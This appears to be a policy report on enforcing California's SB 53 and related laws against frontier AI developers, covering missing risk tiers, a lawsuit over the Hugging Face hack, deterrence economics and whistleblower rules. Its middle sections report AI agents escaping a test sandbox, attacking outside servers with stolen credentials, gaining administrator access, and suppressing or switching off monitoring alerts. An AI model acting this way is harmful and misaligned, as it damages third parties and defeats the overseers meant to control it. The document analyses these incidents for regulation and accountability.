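In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for complying with SB 53, and promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By mid-September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project now accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

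OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally, but its transparency reports still had to summarise the assessments. This accusation is much easier to check than the one against Google, since anyone can search the system cards for the tiers, but it has not led to a public finding either.

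By contrast, the Midas Project's complaint about Anthropic doesn't allege a violation. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could comply more easily than OpenAI, and a regulator would learn less from Anthropic's compliance.

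### The hack that nobody had to report

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents made roughly 17,600 hostile moves over two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarized with AI assistance in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

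The state decided that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, probably because it caused no known injuries. Pho also reports that Senator Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Even a much lower reporting threshold would not have produced an earlier report, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore discover and report fewer incidents without making a false statement.

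This matters because many frontier developers, METR has told Congress, rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That comes closer to a reportable incident, since SB 53's definition covers some deception to get around monitoring. OpenAI may also have reported it confidentially to the state.

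### California v. OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

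One allegation in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from the models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire identifies one of these as the Preparedness Framework's commitment to continuous, robust monitoring.

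OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction to the complaint doesn't define "lost control" or break down the total, which could mix brief escapes with serious attacks. It lists targets besides Hugging Face, including code databases, a foreign government's health records and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator access.

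Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said only two things about the subpoenas, that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and that it would continue to share information. No judge has yet ruled on the suit or the subpoenas.

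Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If candid reports can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will probably want fewer of them. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less carries legal risk too.

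#### An older law with smaller penalties

The complaint's cover cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful" business practice, and the state can use a breach of another statute to prove one. A claim that OpenAI ignored its own framework would fit that approach well. But the penalty that Headwaters Wire reports is the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation for each defendant, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

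At that rate, the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if each of 80 losses of control is a violation, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 hostile moves is one. The state could also try to count misleading statements by how many people saw them. Courts have sometimes accepted high counts. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge found about 275,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. Johnson & Johnson owed $302 million after an appeal.

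Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention either remedy.

Unlike SB 53, the lawsuit also lets the state demand OpenAI's documents and question its staff under oath, as either side can in a civil case. A judge can punish a refusal. California has no inspectors for AI companies, so this may be the first time that state officials can check a frontier developer's account against its internal records. The opportunity came only after a public disaster, and OpenAI's lawyers can still contest every request.

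### Florida, the FTC and the meaning of "deceptive"

Florida had sued OpenAI earlier, on June 1, 2026, over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive trade practices and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The suit has ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

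Florida alleges that OpenAI's marketing was deceptive. The company assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and ran advertisements that showed it helping with farms, car repairs and health care but did not disclose that it can be wrong. Florida contrasts this marketing with studies of chatbot errors and with suicides and mass shootings in which it says ChatGPT played a part. In October, OpenAI responded to similar lawsuits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. At least eight states had sued the company over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case about the hack.

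The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made no public accusation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models. Section 1001 applies to the companies' answers to the FTC.

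California, Florida and the FTC all use broad definitions of deception:

| Law | When a statement is deceptive | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | It is likely to deceive members of the public | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | It is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment | Generally up to $10,000 per violation, if the company knew or should have known |
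| Section 5 of the FTC Act | It is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, about something that matters to their choices | Usually none for a first violation |

None of the three requires proof that the company meant to deceive. An omission can also be deceptive if it leaves people with a false impression. The FTC normally ends a first case with an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

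These laws don't depend on a compute threshold or the definition of a catastrophic risk, so they could cover a false claim about a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 wouldn't cover. But they protect people as consumers. A false statement in a confidential filing with the Office of Emergency Services doesn't deceive consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by its training compute. A company that reported 9.4 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.03 × 10^26 would therefore face little risk under these laws.

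OpenAI could raise a similar objection in the California case, arguing that how it isolates its internal experiments doesn't affect people's decisions to subscribe to ChatGPT. Bonta may not need to win that argument, because the Unfair Competition Law also bans unfair practices and a public nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. He could win by showing that OpenAI's tests were dangerous, without the court ruling on whether the company described them truthfully.

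### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Matter | How the problem came to light | Law | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | The Midas Project compared published documents | SB 53, according to the Midas Project | Accusation within five days of release; no public action in ten months |
| Missing risk tiers | The Midas Project compared published documents | SB 53, according to the Midas Project | Accusation about three months after the first release; no public action |
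| Hugging Face hack | The victim told OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Suit 118 days after OpenAI's announcement; pending |
| ChatGPT marketing | Florida cites advertisements, studies and press reports | Florida's trade practices law and public nuisance | Suit filed in June; pending |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC has not said | FTC Act | Subpoenas confirmed in October; no charges |

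No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty in any of these matters, or under SB 53 at all. This is weak evidence about how the lawsuits will end, since the oldest is six months old and cases of this size often take years. It is stronger evidence about how SB 53 is being enforced, because the Midas Project's accusations required little more than reading public documents, and the state has not publicly acted on them.

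Apart from the FTC inquiry, whose origins aren't public, each case started with something outsiders could see: a missing section in a system card, an intruder on a server or an advertisement. Outsiders couldn't see the count of more than 80 losses of control. Bonta got it by asking OpenAI after a visible hack gave him a reason to. The count is OpenAI's own, and without the details he says the company withheld, Bonta can't tell whether the true number is much higher.

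## Are the penalties large enough to deter companies worth trillions?

No penalty is on record yet, so the best way to judge whether the law deters false reports is to compare what a company could lose by lying with what it could gain. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard method in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people treat breaking the law like any other risky investment and do it if they expect to profit. That assumption probably fits a large company with a finance department and outside lawyers better than it fits a burglar.

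### When a false report pays

A false report pays when

G > p × F

where G is the company's gain from the lie, F is the penalty and p is the probability that the company ends up paying it. The product p × F is the expected penalty. Dividing by F gives the probability at which the lie stops being profitable:

p needed = G / F

A company that saves $200,000 by lying and risks a $1 million penalty will lose money on average if the chance of paying it is above 20%. If the gain is larger than the penalty, the company profits from lying even if it is certain to be fined.

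The probability covers every step between the lie and the payment. If there is a 30% chance that anyone discovers the lie, a 50% chance that the attorney general then sues and a 60% chance that the state wins, p is only 9%. (The percentages are invented.)

Becker noticed that a 1% chance of paying $100 million has the same expected cost as a certainty of paying $1 million. Inspectors and trials are expensive, while raising the fine in a statute costs nothing, so in theory a state can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell describe the resulting basic rule: the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of paying. A polluter who does $1 million of damage and has a one-in-four chance of being fined should be fined $4 million.

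The rule bases fines on harm because some offences do more good than harm, and such fines still allow those offences. It's hard to think of a lie to a safety regulator that does more good than harm, so a fine for lying to one only has to remove the profit.

In the theory, an offender's wealth limits how large a fine can be. The big AI developers are far from that limit. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Legislators could have set much higher maximum fines without bankrupting either company.

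### The maximum penalties next to the companies' size

Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97, the same shares were worth about $1.75 trillion. On December 3, with the share price around $120, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, counting all potential shares. Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion at almost the same price, probably because it counted only existing shares. The first-day figure of $1.75 trillion lies between these two and is accurate enough for comparing penalties.

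OpenAI's value is even less certain. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the latest fundraising valued the company at $1.25 trillion, but EconoTimes calls that figure a reduced target.

The most current measure of revenue is the run rate, which scales a recent period up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Forlini gives roughly $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Alphabet's at half a trillion dollars, as reported in The Indian Awaaz's *Alphabet reports 25% rise in third-quarter revenue to over $127 billion* (2026). Alphabet's share value would be a poor measure of its AI models' worth, since search and related advertising brought in half of its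 third-quarter revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Maximum penalty | Share of Anthropic's value | Share of OpenAI's value | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (federal false statement, one count) | 0.00003% | 0.00004% | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| $1 million (state laws, first violation) | 0.00006% | 0.00008% | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
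| $3 million (New York and Illinois, repeat) | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 3 minutes |
| $365 million (FRONTIER Act bill, $1 million a day for a year) | 0.02% | 0.03% | 39 hours | 2.7 days | 6 hours |
| 3% of annual revenue (EU) | 0.14% | 0.12% | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |

One million dollars is the same share of Anthropic's value as 6 cents is of $100,000. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce that value by $87.5 billion.

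The EU row uses current run rates, which overstates the maximum fine for a fast-growing company, because the maximum depends on revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Three percent of that is $138 million, or about 15 hours of revenue at October's pace. If the Commission fines the company in 2027, the maximum will be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue for the year had already reached $33 billion by the end of September ($16.3 billion in the first half, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter).

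### Why company value is a crude yardstick

The deterrence formula includes what a company gains from a particular lie, not what the company is worth. Even a billionaire won't risk a $500 parking fine to save $2 if a warden checks every car. Some lies about AI likewise gain a company very little.

Suppose a transparency report costs $300,000 in staff time, and a company avoids writing one by hiding that its model crossed 10^26 operations. A $1 million penalty is enough to deter the company if its chance of having to pay is above 30%. The company may save even less than $300,000, since Anthropic wrote when endorsing SB 53 that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow.

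A false test result that lets a model go on sale a month early could bring a gain hundreds of times larger, but the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be the same. A flat maximum therefore deters companies least from the lies that gain them the most, and those lies will often be the ones that hide a danger.

A company's size matters indirectly, because a month's head start is worth more to a company with $81 billion in revenue than to one with $600 million. Managers may also ignore a penalty that their company earns back in six minutes. But these are reasons to estimate the gain from misreporting carefully, and a company's market value is a poor substitute for that estimate.

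### A lie worth $50 million

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue last year finds that its new model fails a safety test. Fixing the problem would take a month. The company instead reports a pass, releases the model on time and makes $50 million more profit than if it had waited.

A $50 million profit is a modest gain for a leading developer. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, according to Nolan. At that margin, earning $50 million requires about $333 million in sales, which Anthropic makes in a day and a half.

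| Law and way of counting | Penalty (F) | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, the same claim in six statements | $6 million | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, violation on the day of publication only | $1 million | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, 100 daily violations | $100 million | 50% |
| FRONTIER Act, 365 daily violations | $365 million | 14% |
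| EU, 5% of the maximum | $30 million | Impossible |
| EU, 44% of the maximum | $264 million | 19% |
| EU, the full 3% of revenue | $600 million | 8% |

The two partial EU fines use the range from the Commission's merger cases.

SB 53 could deter this lie only if a court counted more than 50 violations and the company was almost sure to pay for all of them. Under the federal bill, whether the penalty grows each day matters far more than whether it is raised from $1 million to $2 million or $3 million.

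How violations are counted matters even more under California's Unfair Competition Law. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost a company at most $200,000, which is too little to deter it. As many violations as in the pelvic mesh case would cost up to $687.5 million, and a 7% chance of paying that would be enough to deter it. A company can't know in advance how its violations will be counted, and this uncertainty may make a careful company more honest.

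If the company has a 10% chance of having to pay, the year of daily federal penalties has an expected cost of $36.5 million, so lying is still profitable. The full European fine has an expected cost of $60 million, which makes lying unprofitable, at least if the company pays at once. If the fine came six years later, as Sigma-Aldrich's did, the $600 million would be worth $339 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year, and the chance of paying needed to make lying unprofitable would rise from 8% to 15%.

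The gain could also be much larger. Forlini relays a report that OpenAI's run rate is about 20% below the company's internal expectations, at least partly because its GPT-6.2 model was poorly received. That is a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Revenue isn't profit, and competition from Google and Anthropic must explain some of the gap. But if an honest report cost a developer even $250 million in profit, the probability of a penalty needed to deter a false one would be 68% for a year of federal daily penalties and 42% for the $600 million European fine.

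### Court orders and lost contracts

Courts and regulators can do more than fine. They might order a company to give up its profits from the lie, as California's attorney general has asked in the suit against OpenAI. The company then keeps the gain only if it gets away with the lie, and the formula becomes

p needed = G / (G + F)

If a company gains $50 million from a false statement and, when caught, must return the gain and pay a $1 million fine, the probability of being caught must be about 98% to deter it. That is possible but hardly realistic. Taking back the profit can't deter anyone by itself unless detection is certain, because a company that only has to return the profit when caught still comes out ahead on average.

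An order to stop selling a model is a much bigger threat than a fine. At its October pace, Anthropic takes in about $222 million a day. Losing a model that brings in a tenth of that would cost the company $22 million in sales a day, more than 20 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The EU can restrict or recall a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the US secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, sale or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But the secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a false number in a report wouldn't be enough on its own. A company deciding whether to lie would therefore probably give this threat little weight.

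US agencies can also bar a company that has made false statements from new federal contracts, normally for up to three years. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing one of these contracts would cost a company much more than any state fine, though the profit on such a contract is far below $200 million.

BP's conduct after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 is probably the closest precedent, because it involved a false figure. The company told Congress and investors that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking from its well in the Gulf of Mexico. Government scientists later estimated more than 50,000. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress, along with charges over the deaths of 11 workers, and to pay the SEC $525 million for misleading investors about the leak. The Environmental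 Protection Agency then suspended it from new federal contracts for almost 16 months. The sanctions were heavy, but the leak was also unusually visible. Oil was washing up on beaches, and outside scientists could measure the flow from video of the well, whereas they cannot observe an AI company's training run in this way.

### What a lost reputation costs

The most common reply to the objection that the fines are tiny is that companies fear exposure more than they fear courts. The best-known evidence is *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin. It tracked 585 companies that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002, and measured how far their shares fell as the news came out.

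The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value. Part of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. The researchers subtracted the correction and the legal penalties, and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher borrowing costs. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar in the correction, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. Regulators and courts imposed penalties averaging only $23.5 million per company.

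If anything similar happened to a listed AI developer, the fines would hardly matter. With a 10% chance of exposure, a 0.03% fall in Anthropic's value would be enough to offset a $50 million gain. Exposure is also more likely than a fine, because a newspaper can publish without proving anything to a court.

The estimate has weaknesses, though. It counts as reputational loss whatever remains after subtracting the other losses, so it includes the effect of any other bad news that investors learned at the same time. The sample contains only companies that the authorities pursued, which were probably among the worst. News of an American case also tends to come out over months, through announcements, lawsuits and settlements, so it is hard to tell how much each event contributed to a fall.

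*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) avoided the last problem by using British cases, where regulators usually announced nothing until they had reached a decision. It estimated even larger reputational losses, at almost nine times the fines. But it found these losses only when the company had wronged its customers or investors, and found none when the victims were third parties.

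American pollution cases look similar. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations by listed companies in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties and clean-up would cost, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. This is apparently because customers who stop buying from a company that cheats them don't do the same when its pollution harms other people.

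Reputation seems to protect the public best from dangers that customers share. The people at risk from a misreported bioweapons test are mostly third parties. A business that uses an AI model to write software loses nothing if the developer misstated that test, and may never hear about it. Customers would care even less about an understated compute total. A lie about whether an AI agent deletes files or leaks data would probably be expensive for the developer, because customers would be the victims. Anthropic has more to lose than most developers, since it sells itself as the careful company and recruits people who care about that, but its reputation seems to have the same limit.

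A small reputational loss would also be hard to see, and managers rarely learn to fear losses they can't observe. Anthropic's shares rose 9.5% on December 3 alone, according to ABC Bourse, and a fall of 0.03% would be hard to detect among movements of that size.

### The people who sign

When a company lies, a few managers have decided to do it, and their own gains and risks can be very different from the company's. Shareholders pay the company's fine, while a manager who launches a product on time may collect a bonus and see their shares rise in value.

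Ordinary fines for individuals, such as the $250,000 maximum for a federal felony, mean little to top executives. ABC Bourse reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, each decided to sell about $280 million of their shares soon after the listing. Prison and the end of a career are more serious threats, and an employer can't make them, as Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993). A company can do little worse to a dishonest employee than fire them, so the state may have to punish the employee as well as the company.

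*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked 2,206 people whom the SEC or the Justice Department held responsible for false accounts. By the end of the case, 93% had lost their jobs. More than a quarter faced criminal charges, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

Managers presumably know this, and for many of them it would outweigh any bonus. But these are the consequences for people in cases the authorities brought, and they don't show how likely a case is. The fines under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act fall on the company. A US prosecutor could normally charge an individual only over a false statement to the federal government or to investors.

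### Catching more liars or fining them more

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of being caught (p) has the same effect as doubling the penalty (F). People don't seem to behave that way. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more convincingly than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research is about police and prison, so it may not tell us much about how a company's legal department judges risk.

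There is less evidence on organisations, but it mostly agrees. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and compared the answers with inspectors' ratings of the homes. Compliance had some connection with the perceived chance of detection but essentially none with the perceived severity of punishment.

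In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut water-pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills that hadn't been fined themselves but had learned that the regulator was willing to fine. California has not yet penalized a frontier developer under SB 53, and a first penalty, even a small one, might deter violations more than its amount suggests.

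The evidence is mixed. In Lana Friesen's laboratory experiment, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), participants could break a rule to save money. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of inspection. However, the stakes were small and participants knew the exact odds of inspection, which no AI company does.

For the imaginary developer, the fine has to rise before a change in p, the chance of being penalized, makes much difference. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million, raising p from 10% to 20% adds $100,000 to the expected penalty, while the lie gains the developer $50 million. Raising the fine to $365 million with p still at 10% adds $36.4 million. Raising p to 20% then adds another $36.5 million and makes the lie unprofitable. The research therefore doesn't justify hiring investigators while leaving the fines where they are.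 However, audits and whistleblowers can raise p, and without them a high fine may deter nobody.

### How high fines can make reports worse

Even if larger fines cost no more to impose, there are good reasons not to make them enormous. One is that they can make reports less useful. To help catch money laundering, banks must report suspicious payments and can face heavy fines for missing one. Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if the fine is too high, a bank protects itself by reporting payments it barely suspects, and investigators can no longer find the important reports among the rest. He found this consistent with American data, in which the number of reports rose while prosecutions fell.

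An AI developer could do the same with incidents. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control in testing, and an automated monitor might flag thousands of lesser events. If failing to report one could cost $1 million a day, a sensible lawyer would send them all to the state. The Office of Emergency Services would then have a complete record but not enough time to read it.

High fines can also lead companies to hide evidence better. Arun Malik argued in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that offenders spend more on avoiding detection as the fine rises, so the best fine can be below the highest possible one. Staff at an AI company could discuss bad results by phone, or do the work under a lawyer's direction and claim that it is confidential. The company could also decide not to run a test, so that it has no result to misreport.

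Large penalties also make companies less candid. Every document that a company publishes voluntarily, such as Kaplan's charts of unreleased models, could contain an error, and a company that risks losing 3% of its revenue for a mistake will publish fewer of these documents and fill the rest with vague warnings.

This last argument is plausible, but research on shareholder lawsuits gives it only mixed support. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), by Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, found that companies published more forecasts and longer discussions of their business after US states made one kind of suit harder to bring. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), by Joel Houston and colleagues, found that companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes reduced the risk of a suit, and that the drop was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. Fear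 of a lawsuit can make a company disclose less or lead it to admit a problem early, before investors accuse it of hiding one.

The objections are much stronger against heavy fines for honest mistakes and late forms than against heavy fines for deliberate lies. A company that tells the truth as it knows it has little to fear from fines for lying, provided that courts can tell lies from mistakes. As a further safeguard, Louis Kaplow and Shavell proposed charging offenders who come forward slightly less than the expected penalty (*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, 1994). If the fine is $365 million and the chance of paying it is 10%, a company that corrects its report before anyone asks would pay a little under $36.5 million. Confessing would then be cheaper than waiting, and lying would be no more attractive than before.

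American aviation goes further for honest errors. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for a pilot's unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a confidential NASA programme within 10 days, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. SB 53 has no explicit discount for self-reporting. A judge weighing the severity of a violation might give some credit for a prompt correction, but a company that discovers that its report was false can't count on that when it decides whether to tell the state.

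## What protects an AI employee who reports a false figure?

Two people at the imaginary company know that it has reported something false. An engineer on the training cluster knows that reinforcement learning ran for 30 days, not the reported 20. A researcher on the safety team knows that the model passed several tests of dangerous biology capabilities that the transparency report lists as failed. Both work in California and could be fired for speaking up, but they would have to rely on different laws.

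### The engineer is probably not a "covered employee"

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. According to the text on AGORA, it protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher qualifies, but the engineer, whose job is to keep 25,000 chips busy, probably doesn't. This is a serious gap for compute figures, because the people who know how long a training run lasted are mostly those who run the machines.

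An earlier, broader version of the bill protected any employee, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Luskin (2025) notes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the final text also leaves out consultants and external auditors.

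Whistleblowers have lost cases before because of narrow definitions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, but the Labor Department read it so strictly that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) takes these case numbers from two senators who wrote the provision.

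### Does the false figure have to be dangerous?

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold here as in the rest of SB 53. The employee can also report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, without having to show any danger.

A report of a false figure can therefore qualify for protection even if nobody is at risk. The researcher's report about the biology tests qualifies because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A report that the company skipped a review its framework requires would also qualify. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that California protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold.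 That is correct for warnings about danger, but it overlooks the protection for reporting violations, which matters more when a figure is false.

Protection is less certain for an employee who reports a false compute figure. If the missing ten days hide that the model crossed 10^26 operations, the company has committed a violation by failing to publish a transparency report. If it reported 1.2 × 10^26 instead of 2 × 10^26, it may not have broken the law. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. Someone who reasons that a false compute total is a false statement about risk has a decent argument for protection, even if a court later rejects that reading of the ban.

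The Labor Code chapter is also broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold, while the ban on false statements applies only to frontier models. The chapter could therefore protect a covered employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, too few for a frontier model. It would not protect a report of a false but harmless test result for that model, because the false result wouldn't violate SB 53.

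### Whom the researcher can tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks. It also omits journalists, the European Commission, and watchdogs such as the Midas Project. Luskin adds that it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "attorney general" refers to California's or the federal one.

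The researcher can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. An older law, described in the committee's analysis, requires the state to keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The report is exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of such reports without names.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use to report anonymously. The company has to send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. Anonymity may not last long. If only four people saw the biology results, their manager can guess who complained. But the channel does create a record, and once the directors have read that a published result is wrong,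 the company can hardly claim that it repeated the result in good faith.

### If the company fires the researcher

Suppose the company dismisses the researcher three weeks after the call to the hotline and calls it part of a reorganisation. The researcher has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. A layoff list from before the call would be much better evidence than one from the week after.

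The researcher can also ask for a temporary court order, such as one giving the job back. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing it would make other employees afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the researcher wins, the court can make the company pay the researcher's legal fees.

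SB 53 doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin criticises this omission because whistleblower laws usually spell these remedies out. SB 53 also doesn't ban agreements that send employment disputes to private arbitration. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the whistleblower chapter as adding court orders to whatever remedies employees already have (*California Enacts SB-53*, 2025).

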